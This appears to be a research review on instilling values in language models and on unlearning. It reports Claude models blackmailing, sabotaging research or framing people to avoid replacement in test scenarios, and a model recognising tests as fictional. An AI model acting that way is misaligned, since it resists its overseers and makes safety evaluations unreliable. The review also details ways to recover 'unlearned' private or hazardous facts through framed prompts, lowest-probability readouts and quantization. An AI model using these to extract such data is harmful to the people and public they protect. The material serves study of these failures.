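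Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for such behavior. Safety training might have rewarded it by accident, training on other skills might have encouraged it, or safety training might have left a gap that the model filled with what it had learned in pretraining. They think the third is largely right. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, in which the model had no tools such as email. They argue that when the model was given tools and put in a dramatic situation, it treated the prompt as the start of a story and acted as an AI in such a story would.

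In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 often misbehaved when the scenario called the AI Claude, and considerably more often when it used another name. The weights were the same in both cases, so safety training had left the old pattern in place and overridden it more strongly for the character called Claude.

The researchers also trained a model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AI systems that behave well. The model misbehaved less, even though none of the stories targeted the test scenarios. This shows that stories can change the model's behavior, but it doesn't show that older stories caused the original misbehavior.

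Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained models of 6.9 billion weights with different amounts of text about AI behavior. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave more, and extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

Anthropic's public explanation puts more of the blame on fiction than the technical account does. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". In the technical account, the behavior comes from that text but persists because of the gap in safety training.

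### Teaching actions or reasons

The obvious remedy is to train the model on examples of it behaving well in similar dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues tried this on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved on average in three tests covering blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
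| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind, with more discussion of ethics and values | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on examples of good behavior alone helped surprisingly little. To get responses with more ethical reasoning, the researchers generated the examples with added instructions in the system prompt, then removed those instructions before training. The model thus learned to give ethical reasons without being asked.

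The advice in the last row resembles the tests much less. A user might ask whether to let software defend a power grid without waiting for human approval, and the model discusses the considerations. Before training, another copy of Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, the misbehavior rate was 19%, so the quality of the explanations mattered far more than the choice of topic.

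Outside the three tests, training on the advice data also improved results on a broader automated assessment, while training on dilemmas similar to the tests did not. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas but did not train Claude Opus 4.5 on them. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Training on the dilemmas seems to have suppressed the behavior mainly in situations like the tests.

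Kutasov and colleagues then used synthetic document fine-tuning to teach the constitution itself. They combined documents about it with stories in which an AI acts on the constitution's principles, some of which included the AI's reasons for a decision. In one experiment, this training lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Documents taught the constitution's contents better than chats with the same information did. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less.

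These improvements survived a round of reinforcement learning. However, the models still answered "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" differently, even in Opus 4.5. A model can apparently learn what Claude values without fully applying that knowledge to itself.

In a later experiment, described in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers trained a model only on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its decisions, without any demonstrations of good behavior. The model then behaved dishonestly less often in tasks that nobody interrupted. The Jacobian lens showed words such as "honest" and "integrity" in its activations while it worked. The training had changed the processing that leads to the behavior, but a stronger signal for honesty doesn't show that the older pattern is gone.

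### Reading the rules before practising them

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) separated explaining the rules to a model from training it to follow them. A model spec is a developer's written description of how its model should behave, like Anthropic's constitution. Their method adds a stage between pretraining and the usual fine-tuning.

First, a language model writes documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it. They include internal memos, research reports, blog posts and case studies, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*. In the midtraining step, the model then trains on these documents, as in synthetic document fine-tuning.

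The next stage is fine-tuning on conversations that demonstrate the rules. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), which reuses this part of the method, describes how the conversations are made. A language model generates 100 conversation topics and writes realistic questions about each. It then answers the questions with the spec in its system prompt, and a filter removes poor answers. The training data includes only the questions and answers, so the new model is trained to answer this way without the spec in its prompt.

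A small experiment by Li and colleagues shows why the first stage matters. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on identical conversations in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Before that, one copy had been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a love of affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a love of American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The conversations fitted both explanations, so the documents determined which one the model extended to new subjects.

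The researchers then tested the method on harmful actions by AI agents. Their spec explained how fear of termination can distort judgment, why good ends may not justify harmful means, and how Buddhist ideas about impermanence might help a model accept its own replacement. The fine-tuning conversations were short and involved no tools. In the test, the model worked as an email agent, discovered that the company might replace it, and could leak secrets or endanger an employee to prevent this.

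| Model | No added training | Fine-tuning with written-out reasoning | Midtraining, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither stage achieved this alone. Li and colleagues kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. Midtraining helped at every size, and models that had it needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples to reach a given score. That comparison doesn't count the documents used in midtraining. At the largest sizes, Qwen3 also came close to zero without midtraining if its examples included written-out reasoning, so the test could no longer distinguish between the methods.

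Explaining the rules also made them harder to twist. The researchers compared three specs: five bare rules, the same rules with explanations, and the same rules spelled out in many subrules. After training on the bare rules, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify harm in 20% of cases. The rate was 2% with explanations and 12% with subrules.

By default, midtraining comes before a model has learned to act as an assistant, but the researchers ran the tests on harmful actions with finished chat models, as one of them explains in a discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*. The new documents therefore had to compete with habits from earlier assistant training as well as from pretraining. Because the tests counted only harmful actions, they show a large override but not whether the patterns behind the original 68% have left the weights.

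### The argument from elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued that trained rules are fragile because of a general property of language models, which they called elasticity. Under further training, a model tends to return to the distribution it learned in pretraining, much as a stretched spring returns to its old length.

They treat a language model as a way of compressing text. A token the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store. This is the training loss in different units, so lowering the loss also shortens the stored text. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and the total stored length shrinks most if the model does well on the largest body of text.

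Suppose the pretraining text is k times as large as the alignment text, which teaches the rules. Further training adds a third body of text, l times as large as the alignment text, where k is very large and l very small. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses the pretraining text and the alignment text. Ji and colleagues derive

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

where Θ means "in proportion to, up to a constant factor". If k is 1,000, a small amount of further training changes the model's fit to the alignment text roughly 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining text.

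A simpler case gives the same factor. Suppose k passages show an AI resisting shutdown for every one that shows an AI accepting it, and nothing else in the wording tells them apart. Now add l more passages that show resistance. If the model matches the proportions in the text, its losses are

loss on acceptance = log(k + 1 + l)

loss on resistance = log(1 + 1/(k + l))

Near l = 0, the first rises k times as fast as the second falls. The model already predicts resistance almost perfectly, so extra examples hardly change its loss on resistance.

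This case also shows the theorem's weakest assumption, which is that the model is trained on all three bodies of text together. With k = 1,000, such a model would accept shutdown only about 0.1% of the time even before the extra passages. Real assistants follow their rules far more often because they learned them last and because a chat looks different from a novel. The theorem also assumes that the three bodies of text are independent and that, in each, probability is spread over possible texts according to the same heavy-tailed curve, a Pareto distribution. Ji and colleagues name the choice of this curve as the main limitation of their theory.

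### What the elasticity experiments measured

In the first of two kinds of experiment, Ji and colleagues saved copies of a model at successive points during fine-tuning. They trained earlier copies on later copies' answers, and later copies on earlier copies' answers. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also trained on different answers, so the earlier copies' answers may simply have been easier to predict.

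Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behavior, either safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and could end up lower than those of models trained on fewer. The decline then slowed, which the researchers attribute to the models being close to their pretraining distribution.

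Among Qwen models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights, the initial fall was steeper in the larger ones. It was also steeper in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. We would expect this if the pull comes from pretraining, but larger models may also learn any new behavior faster, including bad behavior.

A rapid return of the old behavior suggests that fine-tuning had suppressed it, but the experiment can't establish this without comparison to a model that never had the behavior. The later training also pushed directly against the earlier training. When the researchers reversed the order in another run and taught the bad behavior first, the good behavior quickly replaced it. The evidence for drift toward pretraining would be clearer if the old behavior returned during training unrelated to the rule.

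### Whether later training wears a rule away

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, came closer to that test. They used synthetic documents to teach models compassion for animals, then continued with unrelated instruction training. After 5,000 examples, the advantage from the documents had disappeared. The score doesn't show whether the new value had left the weights or was only suppressed in answers, which can happen to a new rule as well as to an old habit.

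In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a similarly disappointing result. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, using the dataset from Tice and colleagues. They trained a second copy on documents about AI systems that behave badly, and gave a third neither kind. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and reasoning.

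On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. In more realistic chats, the first two mostly scored alike, and both did at least as well as the third. When the model acted as an agent, the average scores didn't differ significantly. Documents about bad behavior may have helped because they drew attention to AI safety, whatever the AI in them did.

By contrast, Kutasov and colleagues' improvements survived reinforcement learning, but that training targeted harmlessness, so it supported the rules they had taught. OpenAI deliberately left safety training out. The documents also differed, since Anthropic's explained principles at length, while OpenAI's told of an AI choosing a good or bad action. The results suggest that a trained rule lasts when later training supports it and may fade when later training does not address it. This is a weaker claim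 than elasticity, and ordinary forgetting could explain it without any special pull toward pretraining.

In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, Google DeepMind describes teaching Gemini 3 Flash a set of traits by training it on documents and then on chats. For many weeks, midtraining often severely damaged the model's abilities, but the documents eventually improved most of the safety scores. Early versions could list the traits when asked but failed to show them in conversation.

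To teach the model to seek clarification when a request was vague, the researchers trained it on many example chats that showed this behavior. It began to ask for clarification all the time, even in reply to "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable, but the data contained too few cases where the model should just answer. Mixing in ordinary chat data helped prevent such problems.

### Where refusal sits in the network

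Refusing harmful requests is one of the most familiar trained rules. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, found that a tiny, separable share of the units in one model's feed-forward layers controlled the form of its refusals. Disabling these units usually changed the wording, but the model still complied with almost no harmful requests.

The arrangement also varies by model family. It is concentrated in Qwen models and more spread out in Llama models, and the same kind of intervention had no effect in a Gemma model.

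Liu and colleagues argue that such concentrated groups form when later training opposes a tendency from pretraining, here the tendency to continue any text. Refusal would then be an override, in which one signal works against another, as in the interference that Goel and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Disabling the units didn't make the model comply, so the experiment doesn't show whether the older tendency survived.

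### When the model recognizes the test

A low rate of blackmail is weaker evidence if the model identifies the scenario as fictional. Kutasov and colleagues tested models that were pretrained before the blackmail scenario was published, so the pretraining data couldn't have included it. But a model can still detect that a situation looks staged.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed the executive in this test. When Anthropic applied the Jacobian lens, the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the model's activations before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed the internal patterns for these and related words and reran the scenario, the model sometimes resorted to blackmail. The share of runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, according to the full paper as quoted in Thezvi's *No Space Like J-Space*.

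This is the clearest evidence of suppression among these results. The researchers didn't retrain the model or suggest blackmail to it, so the behavior must still have been available in the weights. Sonnet 4.5 is one of the two released models that Anthropic had trained on dilemmas resembling the test. It may have learned partly that such situations call for good behavior and partly how to recognize them. Removing internal patterns could also disturb a model's judgment more generally, so the result doesn't show how often Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail someone in a real office.

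Midtraining could make this problem worse. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of recent research, reports that models score as safer on benchmarks after training on text that describes how evaluations work. Documents about AI safety may contain such descriptions, and OpenAI's researchers warn that midtraining of this kind might make models better at spotting tests rather than better behaved. To check which has happened, a developer could suppress models' recognition of the test, as Anthropic did for a single model, and compare those with and without midtraining.

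## Unlearning made-up authors, and the questions that brought them back

When the aim is to remove material completely, anything left over may count as failure. In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), an early attempt, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft tried to make Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, forget J. K. Rowling's books. They trained a second copy further on the books, used it to identify the words that only someone familiar with the books would predict, and fine-tuned the original model to prefer ordinary alternatives. According to IBM's Indonesian explainer, *Mengajar model bahasa besar untuk “melupakan” konten yang tidak diinginkan*, the model described the hero of Rowling's novels when asked who Harry Potter is, but after the fine-tuning it described a British actor, writer and director.

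That answer shows an override, but not what happened to the old knowledge. Comparing the model with a reference model, Llama 2 retrained without the books, would have revealed more, but the retraining was too expensive. It would also have been hard to decide what else to leave out, since the web is full of reviews, summaries and fan fiction about Harry Potter.

### Two hundred authors who never existed

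Pratyush Maini and colleagues avoided this problem in 2024 by inventing the material to be forgotten. Their benchmark, TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), has 20 questions and answers for each of 200 made-up authors, on such things as birthplace, parents, prizes and books. GPT-4 wrote the profiles. As *KUDA* (2026) points out, no model can have been pretrained on facts about these people, so experimenters control all the information about them that a model is trained on.

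The experimenters first fine-tune a model on all 200 authors. They then choose 2, 10 or 20 authors as the forget set and apply an unlearning method. To make the reference model, they fine-tune the same pretrained model on only the authors to be kept, which takes little compute because the fine-tuning is short.

The test is clean but has two weaknesses. Ren and colleagues warned that facts a model has only just learned may be unusually fragile. A model can also partly guess the answers. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) tested a reference model that had never seen the forgotten authors but had seen 180 others described in the same style. Its loss on the forgotten authors was only about 0.5 to 2, compared with about 8 on new questions unlike any in the training data.

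TOFU's main score, forget quality, compares the unlearned model with the reference model. For each question about a forgotten author, the experimenters calculate

truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of a reworded right answer

after adjusting for the length of the answers. A model that knows the fact has a low ratio. The unlearned model and the reference model each produce a set of ratios, and a standard statistical test (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) compares the two sets. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution.

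A forget quality of 0.99 therefore means that the test found almost no difference, not that the model has forgotten 99% of the material. The score also depends on the number of questions, because the test can miss a real difference when the sample is small. If the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is 10 percentage points, forget quality is about 0.99 with 40 questions and about 0.04 with 400. The test also uses only the probabilities of prewritten answers, so it doesn't measure what the model writes itself.

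### Pushing an answer down without a floor

If y is the answer to question x and η is the step size, each step of gradient ascent changes the weights θ by

θ ← θ + η ∇L, where L = −log p(y | x)

The loss L has no upper limit. Cutting the right answer's probability p from 0.01 to one in ten billion raises L from 4.6 to 23, although no user would notice the difference. In ordinary training, the push on the right answer's score is proportional to 1 − p, so it weakens as the model learns. Gradient ascent pushes the score down by the same amount, so its push is strongest when p is close to zero.

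A toy example shows how unlearning one author can damage what a model knows about another. Suppose the model gives the right birthplace with probability 0.90 for an author it should forget and 0.95 for one it should keep. Each fact has a single score, the log-odds of the right answer, and the step size is 0.1. Because the two facts share part of their representation, each step that lowers the first score also lowers the second by a fifth as much.

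| Method | Steps | Forgotten author | Kept author |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Gradient ascent | About 160 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| Gradient ascent | 1,000 | Below 10⁻³⁸ | Below 10⁻⁶ |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 1,000 | Below 10⁻³⁰ | 0.80 |
| NPO | 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.81 |

After 160 steps, the model almost never gives the first birthplace and still usually gives the second. The remaining 840 steps bring no further benefit, and by the end the model can no longer give the second birthplace either.

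In a real model, the shared part includes ordinary language. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* that the method wrecks other abilities because it penalizes every token in the forget set, including common words such as "get" and "on". They found that in collapsed models, no word in the question still had much influence on the output.

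Developers usually protect what the model should keep by adding a retain term, so that they minimize −L(forget) + λL(retain). In the toy example with λ = 1, the retain term raises the kept author's score by 1 − q, where q is the probability of the right answer, and the overlap with the forgotten author lowers it by 0.2. The score therefore settles where q = 0.80. But the retain term directly protects only what is in the retain set. The score of a third author who is in neither set, and who overlaps equally with the other two, would still fall at four fifths of the original rate. The forgotten author's loss can also still grow without limit.

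Retain terms can also fail in practice. *SIMU* (2025) prints sample answers from a small OLMo model after unlearning of this kind. One question came from the material the model was supposed to keep, and the correct answer ended with a statement that a character's name is not known. The unlearned model began the sentence correctly, then repeated the word "known".

Negative preference optimization (NPO) builds a brake into the forgetting itself. Let p₀ be the probability that the model gave the answer before unlearning. The loss to minimize is

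L(NPO) = (2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where β controls the strength of the brake. This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent push multiplied by a weight:

w = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

At the start p = p₀, so w = 1 and NPO is identical to gradient ascent. As p falls, w falls too. In the toy example with β = 1, w is only 0.02 once p has dropped from 0.90 to 0.01. After 1,000 steps, the forgotten birthplace has a probability of 0.006 and the kept one 0.81, even without a retain term. With a smaller β, w falls more slowly as p drops, and as β approaches zero NPO becomes gradient ascent.

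The brake depends only on the probability of the training answer given the training question. Once that probability is low, NPO makes little further change to the model, whether or not the fact can still be retrieved in another way.

### High scores, recovered facts

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tested for such routes in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, which Microsoft Research publicized in November 2026. They taught Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct facts about all 200 TOFU authors, then applied six unlearning methods. They scored the results with *OpenUnlearning*, a shared testing framework from Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025).

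Four of the methods change the model's weights: NPO; SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO; AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers; and RMU, which scrambles the model's activations. The other two change only the input. SPUL adds a few trained vectors to it, and ICUL puts examples with wrong answers in the prompt.

For the four methods that change the weights, the researchers then tried to recover the forgotten facts by asking about them in eight different styles. These included giving the model a role, claiming special authority, rewording the question, making it hypothetical, offering multiple choices, and providing a text to complete. A second language model wrote the questions and revised them when they failed. A third, trained on TOFU, scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the right answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

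| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors | Recovery rate, 2 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 | Not tested |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 | Not tested |
| No unlearning | – | – | – | 87.5% |

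Models trained with NPO, SimNPO and AltPO were almost indistinguishable in forget quality from a model never trained on the made-up authors. But the new questions recovered facts about those authors from them nearly as often as from the model that had not undergone unlearning.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the two methods that don't change the weights fail as the forget set grows. Part of the drop in their scores may come from the larger sample, because the same difference is much easier to detect with 400 questions from 20 authors. For the same reason, the high scores in the 20-author column are more impressive than those in the 2-author column, but the recovery test covered only two authors.

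Questions that used claims of authority or similar framings succeeded in 82.5% to 90% of cases, compared with 45% to 70% for multiple-choice questions. But the framing may not have been what brought the facts back, since the most direct style, which did little more than ask for a full and factual answer, succeeded in 77.5% to 82.5% of cases. Gupta and colleagues don't report how often the unlearned models gave the answer when asked the original question without framing, so some of these facts may never have been hidden. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) shows one such failure with another method, SatImp. The unlearned model repeated its old answer word for word when asked whether a TOFU geologist and author held a teaching post.

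A bigger gap is that the researchers didn't put their questions to a reference model, so nobody knows how often a model never trained on the two authors would appear to remember them. In their leading example, they asked where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The SimNPO model correctly answered Kuwait City, but anyone could guess that from his name.

The automatic judge also gave credit for wrong answers. The same author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. An unlearned model called them an architect and a journalist, and the judge scored the answer 0.739. When one of the researchers checked ten answers by hand without seeing the scores, the judge was right about seven. It had counted two wrong answers as recoveries and missed one real recovery. The ten were chosen for variety, so they don't give an error rate for the whole study.

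Guessing can't explain every recovery, though. One model correctly named the Prix Goncourt as Al-Kuwaiti's award. Another reproduced a long sentence about how the other author's parents, an artist and a sociologist, had shaped his writing. If the recoveries were mostly lucky guesses, the same easy questions should have succeeded against every method, but the judge's scores for different methods were only weakly correlated (between −0.02 and 0.29). This is only modest evidence against guessing, because noisy scoring could also weaken the correlations.

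The study shows that a model can score high on forget quality while users can still extract the facts from it. Its results don't establish what share of the roughly 75% was real memory.

Translating the questions into seven other languages recovered far less, with only 2.95% of the answers sharing enough words with the right one to count. The low figure may be due more to the measure than to the models. The researchers found no matches in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. If they compared the answers with English text, even a correct answer in another script would have scored close to zero. They also give no figure for the original model in those languages.

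Asking a model questions probably doesn't reveal everything it retains after unlearning. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) cites earlier work in which brief retraining tended to recover at least as much knowledge as clever prompts did.

### Wordings the training never used

Yang and Yeung did include the missing control. They taught two groups of invented facts, one to forget and one to keep, to nine small open models with at most 1.7 billion weights each. For each case they built a reference model by repeating the training without the facts to be forgotten. They then used various methods to produce 820 unlearned models and compared them with the references, using both the wordings from training and paraphrases that appeared in no stage of training.

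Many models that matched the reference on the trained wordings still retained the facts. On the paraphrases, their average loss was 2.82 lower than if they had never learned the facts, a difference that makes the right answer about 17 times as probable. Variation between training runs doesn't explain this gap. When the researchers rebuilt the same reference model several times, the losses on individual facts usually differed by less than 0.93, although one family of models varied much more.

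Gradient ascent, NPO and a third method that trains on the model's outputs mostly suppressed the particular wordings they trained on. Between 77% and 87% of the models they produced failed the paraphrase test. Methods that alter the weights directly did better on paraphrases but also damaged the facts the models were supposed to keep. One of these methods subtracts a change in weights, much as Rezaei and colleagues do.

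The third output-based method trains the model to reproduce the probabilities it gave on the forget set before it was taught that material. On TOFU, it came much closer to the real reference model than gradient ascent or NPO did when the questions were worded as in training. But in the paraphrase experiments, none of the models it produced passed the researchers' final standard.

Paraphrased questions can't prove erasure either. Yang and Yeung built a fake from a model that still contained all the knowledge, subtracting 10 from the scores of the answers it was supposed to have forgotten just before output. In 12 of 45 cases, the fake passed every test based on outputs, including the paraphrases. Someone with access to the weights, or the ability to retrain the model, would have found the knowledge at once.

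### Answers at the bottom of the list

A model's probabilities can reveal an answer that the model never gives. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number. They taught these details to DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B until the models could repeat every answer exactly, then used five methods to unlearn some of the answers.

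Unlike the made-up authors' prizes and parents, these details each have exactly one right form, and nobody can guess them. The researchers could therefore score forgetting from 0% to 100% by how wrong the recovered detail was, without using a language model as judge.

After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the retained answers, DeepSeek-7B answered questions about postcodes with nonsense, and its error was 100%. The researchers still recovered about 97% of the postcode information. For each position in a Canadian postcode, they considered only the characters that could appear there, either letters or digits, and picked the one with the lowest probability under the model. Random guessing would get about 7% of the characters right.

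Picking the least likely characters works because gradient ascent can keep lowering the probability of the right answer without limit. The unlearned model ranks the right letter of a postcode last among the 26, whereas a model that had never seen a postcode could rank it anywhere. The researchers confirmed this with a reference model that had never learned the details. Picking its least likely characters revealed nothing about postcodes or insurance numbers.

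The postcode result is based on only five people, but the same trick also worked for birth years and blood types, where the forget sets covered twenty people. The other gradient-ascent methods gave similar results.

Another method trained the model to say that it didn't know. The right answer was still among the model's most likely outputs, below the refusal. When the researchers limited the model to possible answers and took the most likely one, the error fell from 82% to 3% for birth years and from 53% to 33% for insurance numbers.

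NPO resisted both tricks better. It stops pushing the right answer down before it reaches the bottom of the list, so the answer ends up somewhere in the middle, where checking either end doesn't reveal it. The answer had not disappeared, though, because when the researchers collected the model's most probable postcodes, the best of them was closer to the truth than the best of an equal number of random ones. NPO also forgot less in the first place, with an error of only 55% for birth years.

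These tests require an investigator who can read the model's probabilities and knows the question, the format of the detail and the words that lead up to it. An auditor or anyone else with a copy of the weights could realistically run them, but a customer who sees only finished answers couldn't. Hu and colleagues found that unlearning strong enough to resist recovery often damaged the model's other abilities across the settings they tried.

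### Reminding the model which words matter

A customer could use the method that Zhang and colleagues tested, since it changes only the prompt. They first measured how much each word in a question contributes to the answer:

contribution = log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question without the word)

In a question about a nurses' pay rise in Scotland, for example, "rise" and "Scotland" contributed a lot. The researchers compared these keywords before and after unlearning. On questions about news, the model still relied on much the same keywords in 70% of the cases where it remembered the answer, but in only 35% of the cases where it seemed to have forgotten it. They suggest that unlearning often breaks the link between the keywords and the answer but leaves the answer itself in place.

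To test this, they added a short instruction to the question telling the model to focus on the keywords. They tried it on three models and six unlearning methods, and counted how many forgotten answers came back. For comparison, they sampled several answers to the unchanged question.

| Material to forget | Recovered by sampling | Recovered by emphasizing keywords |
|---|---|---|
| BBC news articles | 33.8% | 51.2% |
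| Harry Potter books | 15.3% | 30.7% |
| Multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | 31.3% | 54.4% |

Recovery rates varied widely around the averages. For news, emphasizing keywords recovered 9.5% of the answers after RMU and 73.1% after NPO combined with ordinary training on a retain set.

The last row is the weakest evidence. The researchers tried different combinations of keywords for each question, and repeated attempts at a multiple-choice question sometimes succeed by luck. Three independent guesses among four options include the right one 58% of the time. The news and Harry Potter questions aren't multiple-choice, so luck is a less likely explanation for them, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how well the procedure works on a model that never read the material. They also took the keywords from the model as it was before unlearning. Someone without that model would have to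 guess them, though the important words in a short question are usually obvious.

Longer unlearning didn't solve the problem. When the researchers kept training with one version of NPO, the forgotten answers were easy to recover at first, but later the model produced irrelevant or meaningless ones. None of the six methods reached a point where the answers were hard to recover and the model still worked well.

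### What rounding the weights brings back

Forgotten answers can also return when nobody is trying to recover them. Developers often compress a finished model by quantization, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. With 4 bits per weight, for instance, the weights in each group can take only 16 different values.

Rounding can cancel a small change. Suppose the permitted values are 0.05 apart, and unlearning moves a weight from 0.137 to 0.131. Both round to 0.15, so the compressed model has the same value for this weight as it would have had without unlearning. The retain term and NPO's brake both tend to keep the changes small, which protects other abilities but makes rounding more likely to cancel the unlearning.

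Hu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which quantization (compressing a model by rounding its weights) partly restored forgotten knowledge on standard benchmarks. In their own experiments with private details, quantization recovered little by itself. It helped more when combined with reading the restricted probabilities, but the choice of which characters to read mattered far more. Whether quantization undoes unlearning therefore seems to depend on the material and on how far the unlearning method moved the weights. A developer who tests only the full-precision model can't assume that the results hold for a quantized release.

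## Inside models that were made to forget hazardous knowledge

Rewording questions, restricting probabilities and rounding weights can all bring back an answer that unlearning seemed to remove, but these methods don't show what happened to the answer inside the network. To find out, researchers have studied models that others trained to forget knowledge that could help someone make a weapon or break into computer systems.

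### A question set and a method

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both the usual test for this kind of forgetting and one of the best-known methods for producing it. The test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and the questions are a proxy because a public test can't contain the dangerous details. According to TIME's *Researchers Unveil Method to Purge AI of Dangerous Knowledge*, experts listed the ways someone could do harm in their field, then wrote questions about the knowledge this would require, leaving out anything sensitive. One question, for example, is which feature of the Epstein-Barr virus is often useful for studying related viruses.

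A high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous. GPT-4 got 82% on the biology questions, yet other research at the time suggested that it was no more useful to a would-be bioterrorist than the internet. But Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which helped create the test, told TIME that a system with a sufficiently low score was very likely safe. That inference is reasonable if the model never learned the material, but weaker if someone trained it to score badly.

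The paper's unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), does not push down the probability of particular answers, as gradient ascent and NPO do. It changes the activations at one layer partway through the network. Before training, the developer picks a random direction u, of length 1, and a large number c. The loss has two parts:

loss = average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² over hazardous text + λ · average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over other text

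Here h(x) stands for the model's activations on a text x, and h₀(x) for the original model's activations on the same text. The first part pushes the activations on every hazardous text toward the same large, meaningless vector, whose direction u stays fixed throughout training. The second part keeps the activations on harmless text where they were.

Li, Pan and colleagues reported in 2024 that RMU lowered scores on WMDP while preserving general abilities, including in biology and computer science. They suggested unlearning might be a practical way to reduce misuse. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, where researchers developed the method, hoped unlearning would become standard in future models.

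### Noise over the knowledge

RMU's loss rewards scrambled activations at one layer, so a model can achieve a low loss without losing any facts from its weights. In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) spent a few days comparing the open model Zephyr 7B with one RMU version of it to see whether this had happened.

On hazardous prompts, the two models' activations were similar until layer 8, the layer RMU had targeted. At that layer, the RMU model's activations became much larger and stopped resembling the original's. Its answers were gibberish. When Arditi and Chughtai asked for a mutation that makes influenza resistant to a drug, it wrote "The" and a string of blank lines.

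A rough calculation shows how one added vector could do this. Suppose the useful content of an activation has length 10, and RMU adds a vector of length 100 at right angles to it. As in the simple memory Palit and colleagues studied, normalization then shrinks the useful content, in this case to about a tenth of its original size. The content keeps its internal proportions, but later layers receive a much weaker signal.

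Removing the added vector undoes only part of the unlearning. Arditi and Chughtai estimated the vector's direction for each of the two hazardous subjects and stopped the model from using it. The model wrote coherent sentences again and regained about 71% of the score it had lost on biology questions and 45% of what it had lost on cybersecurity. If unlearning had cut a score from 65% to 30%, for example, a 71% recovery would bring it back to about 55%.

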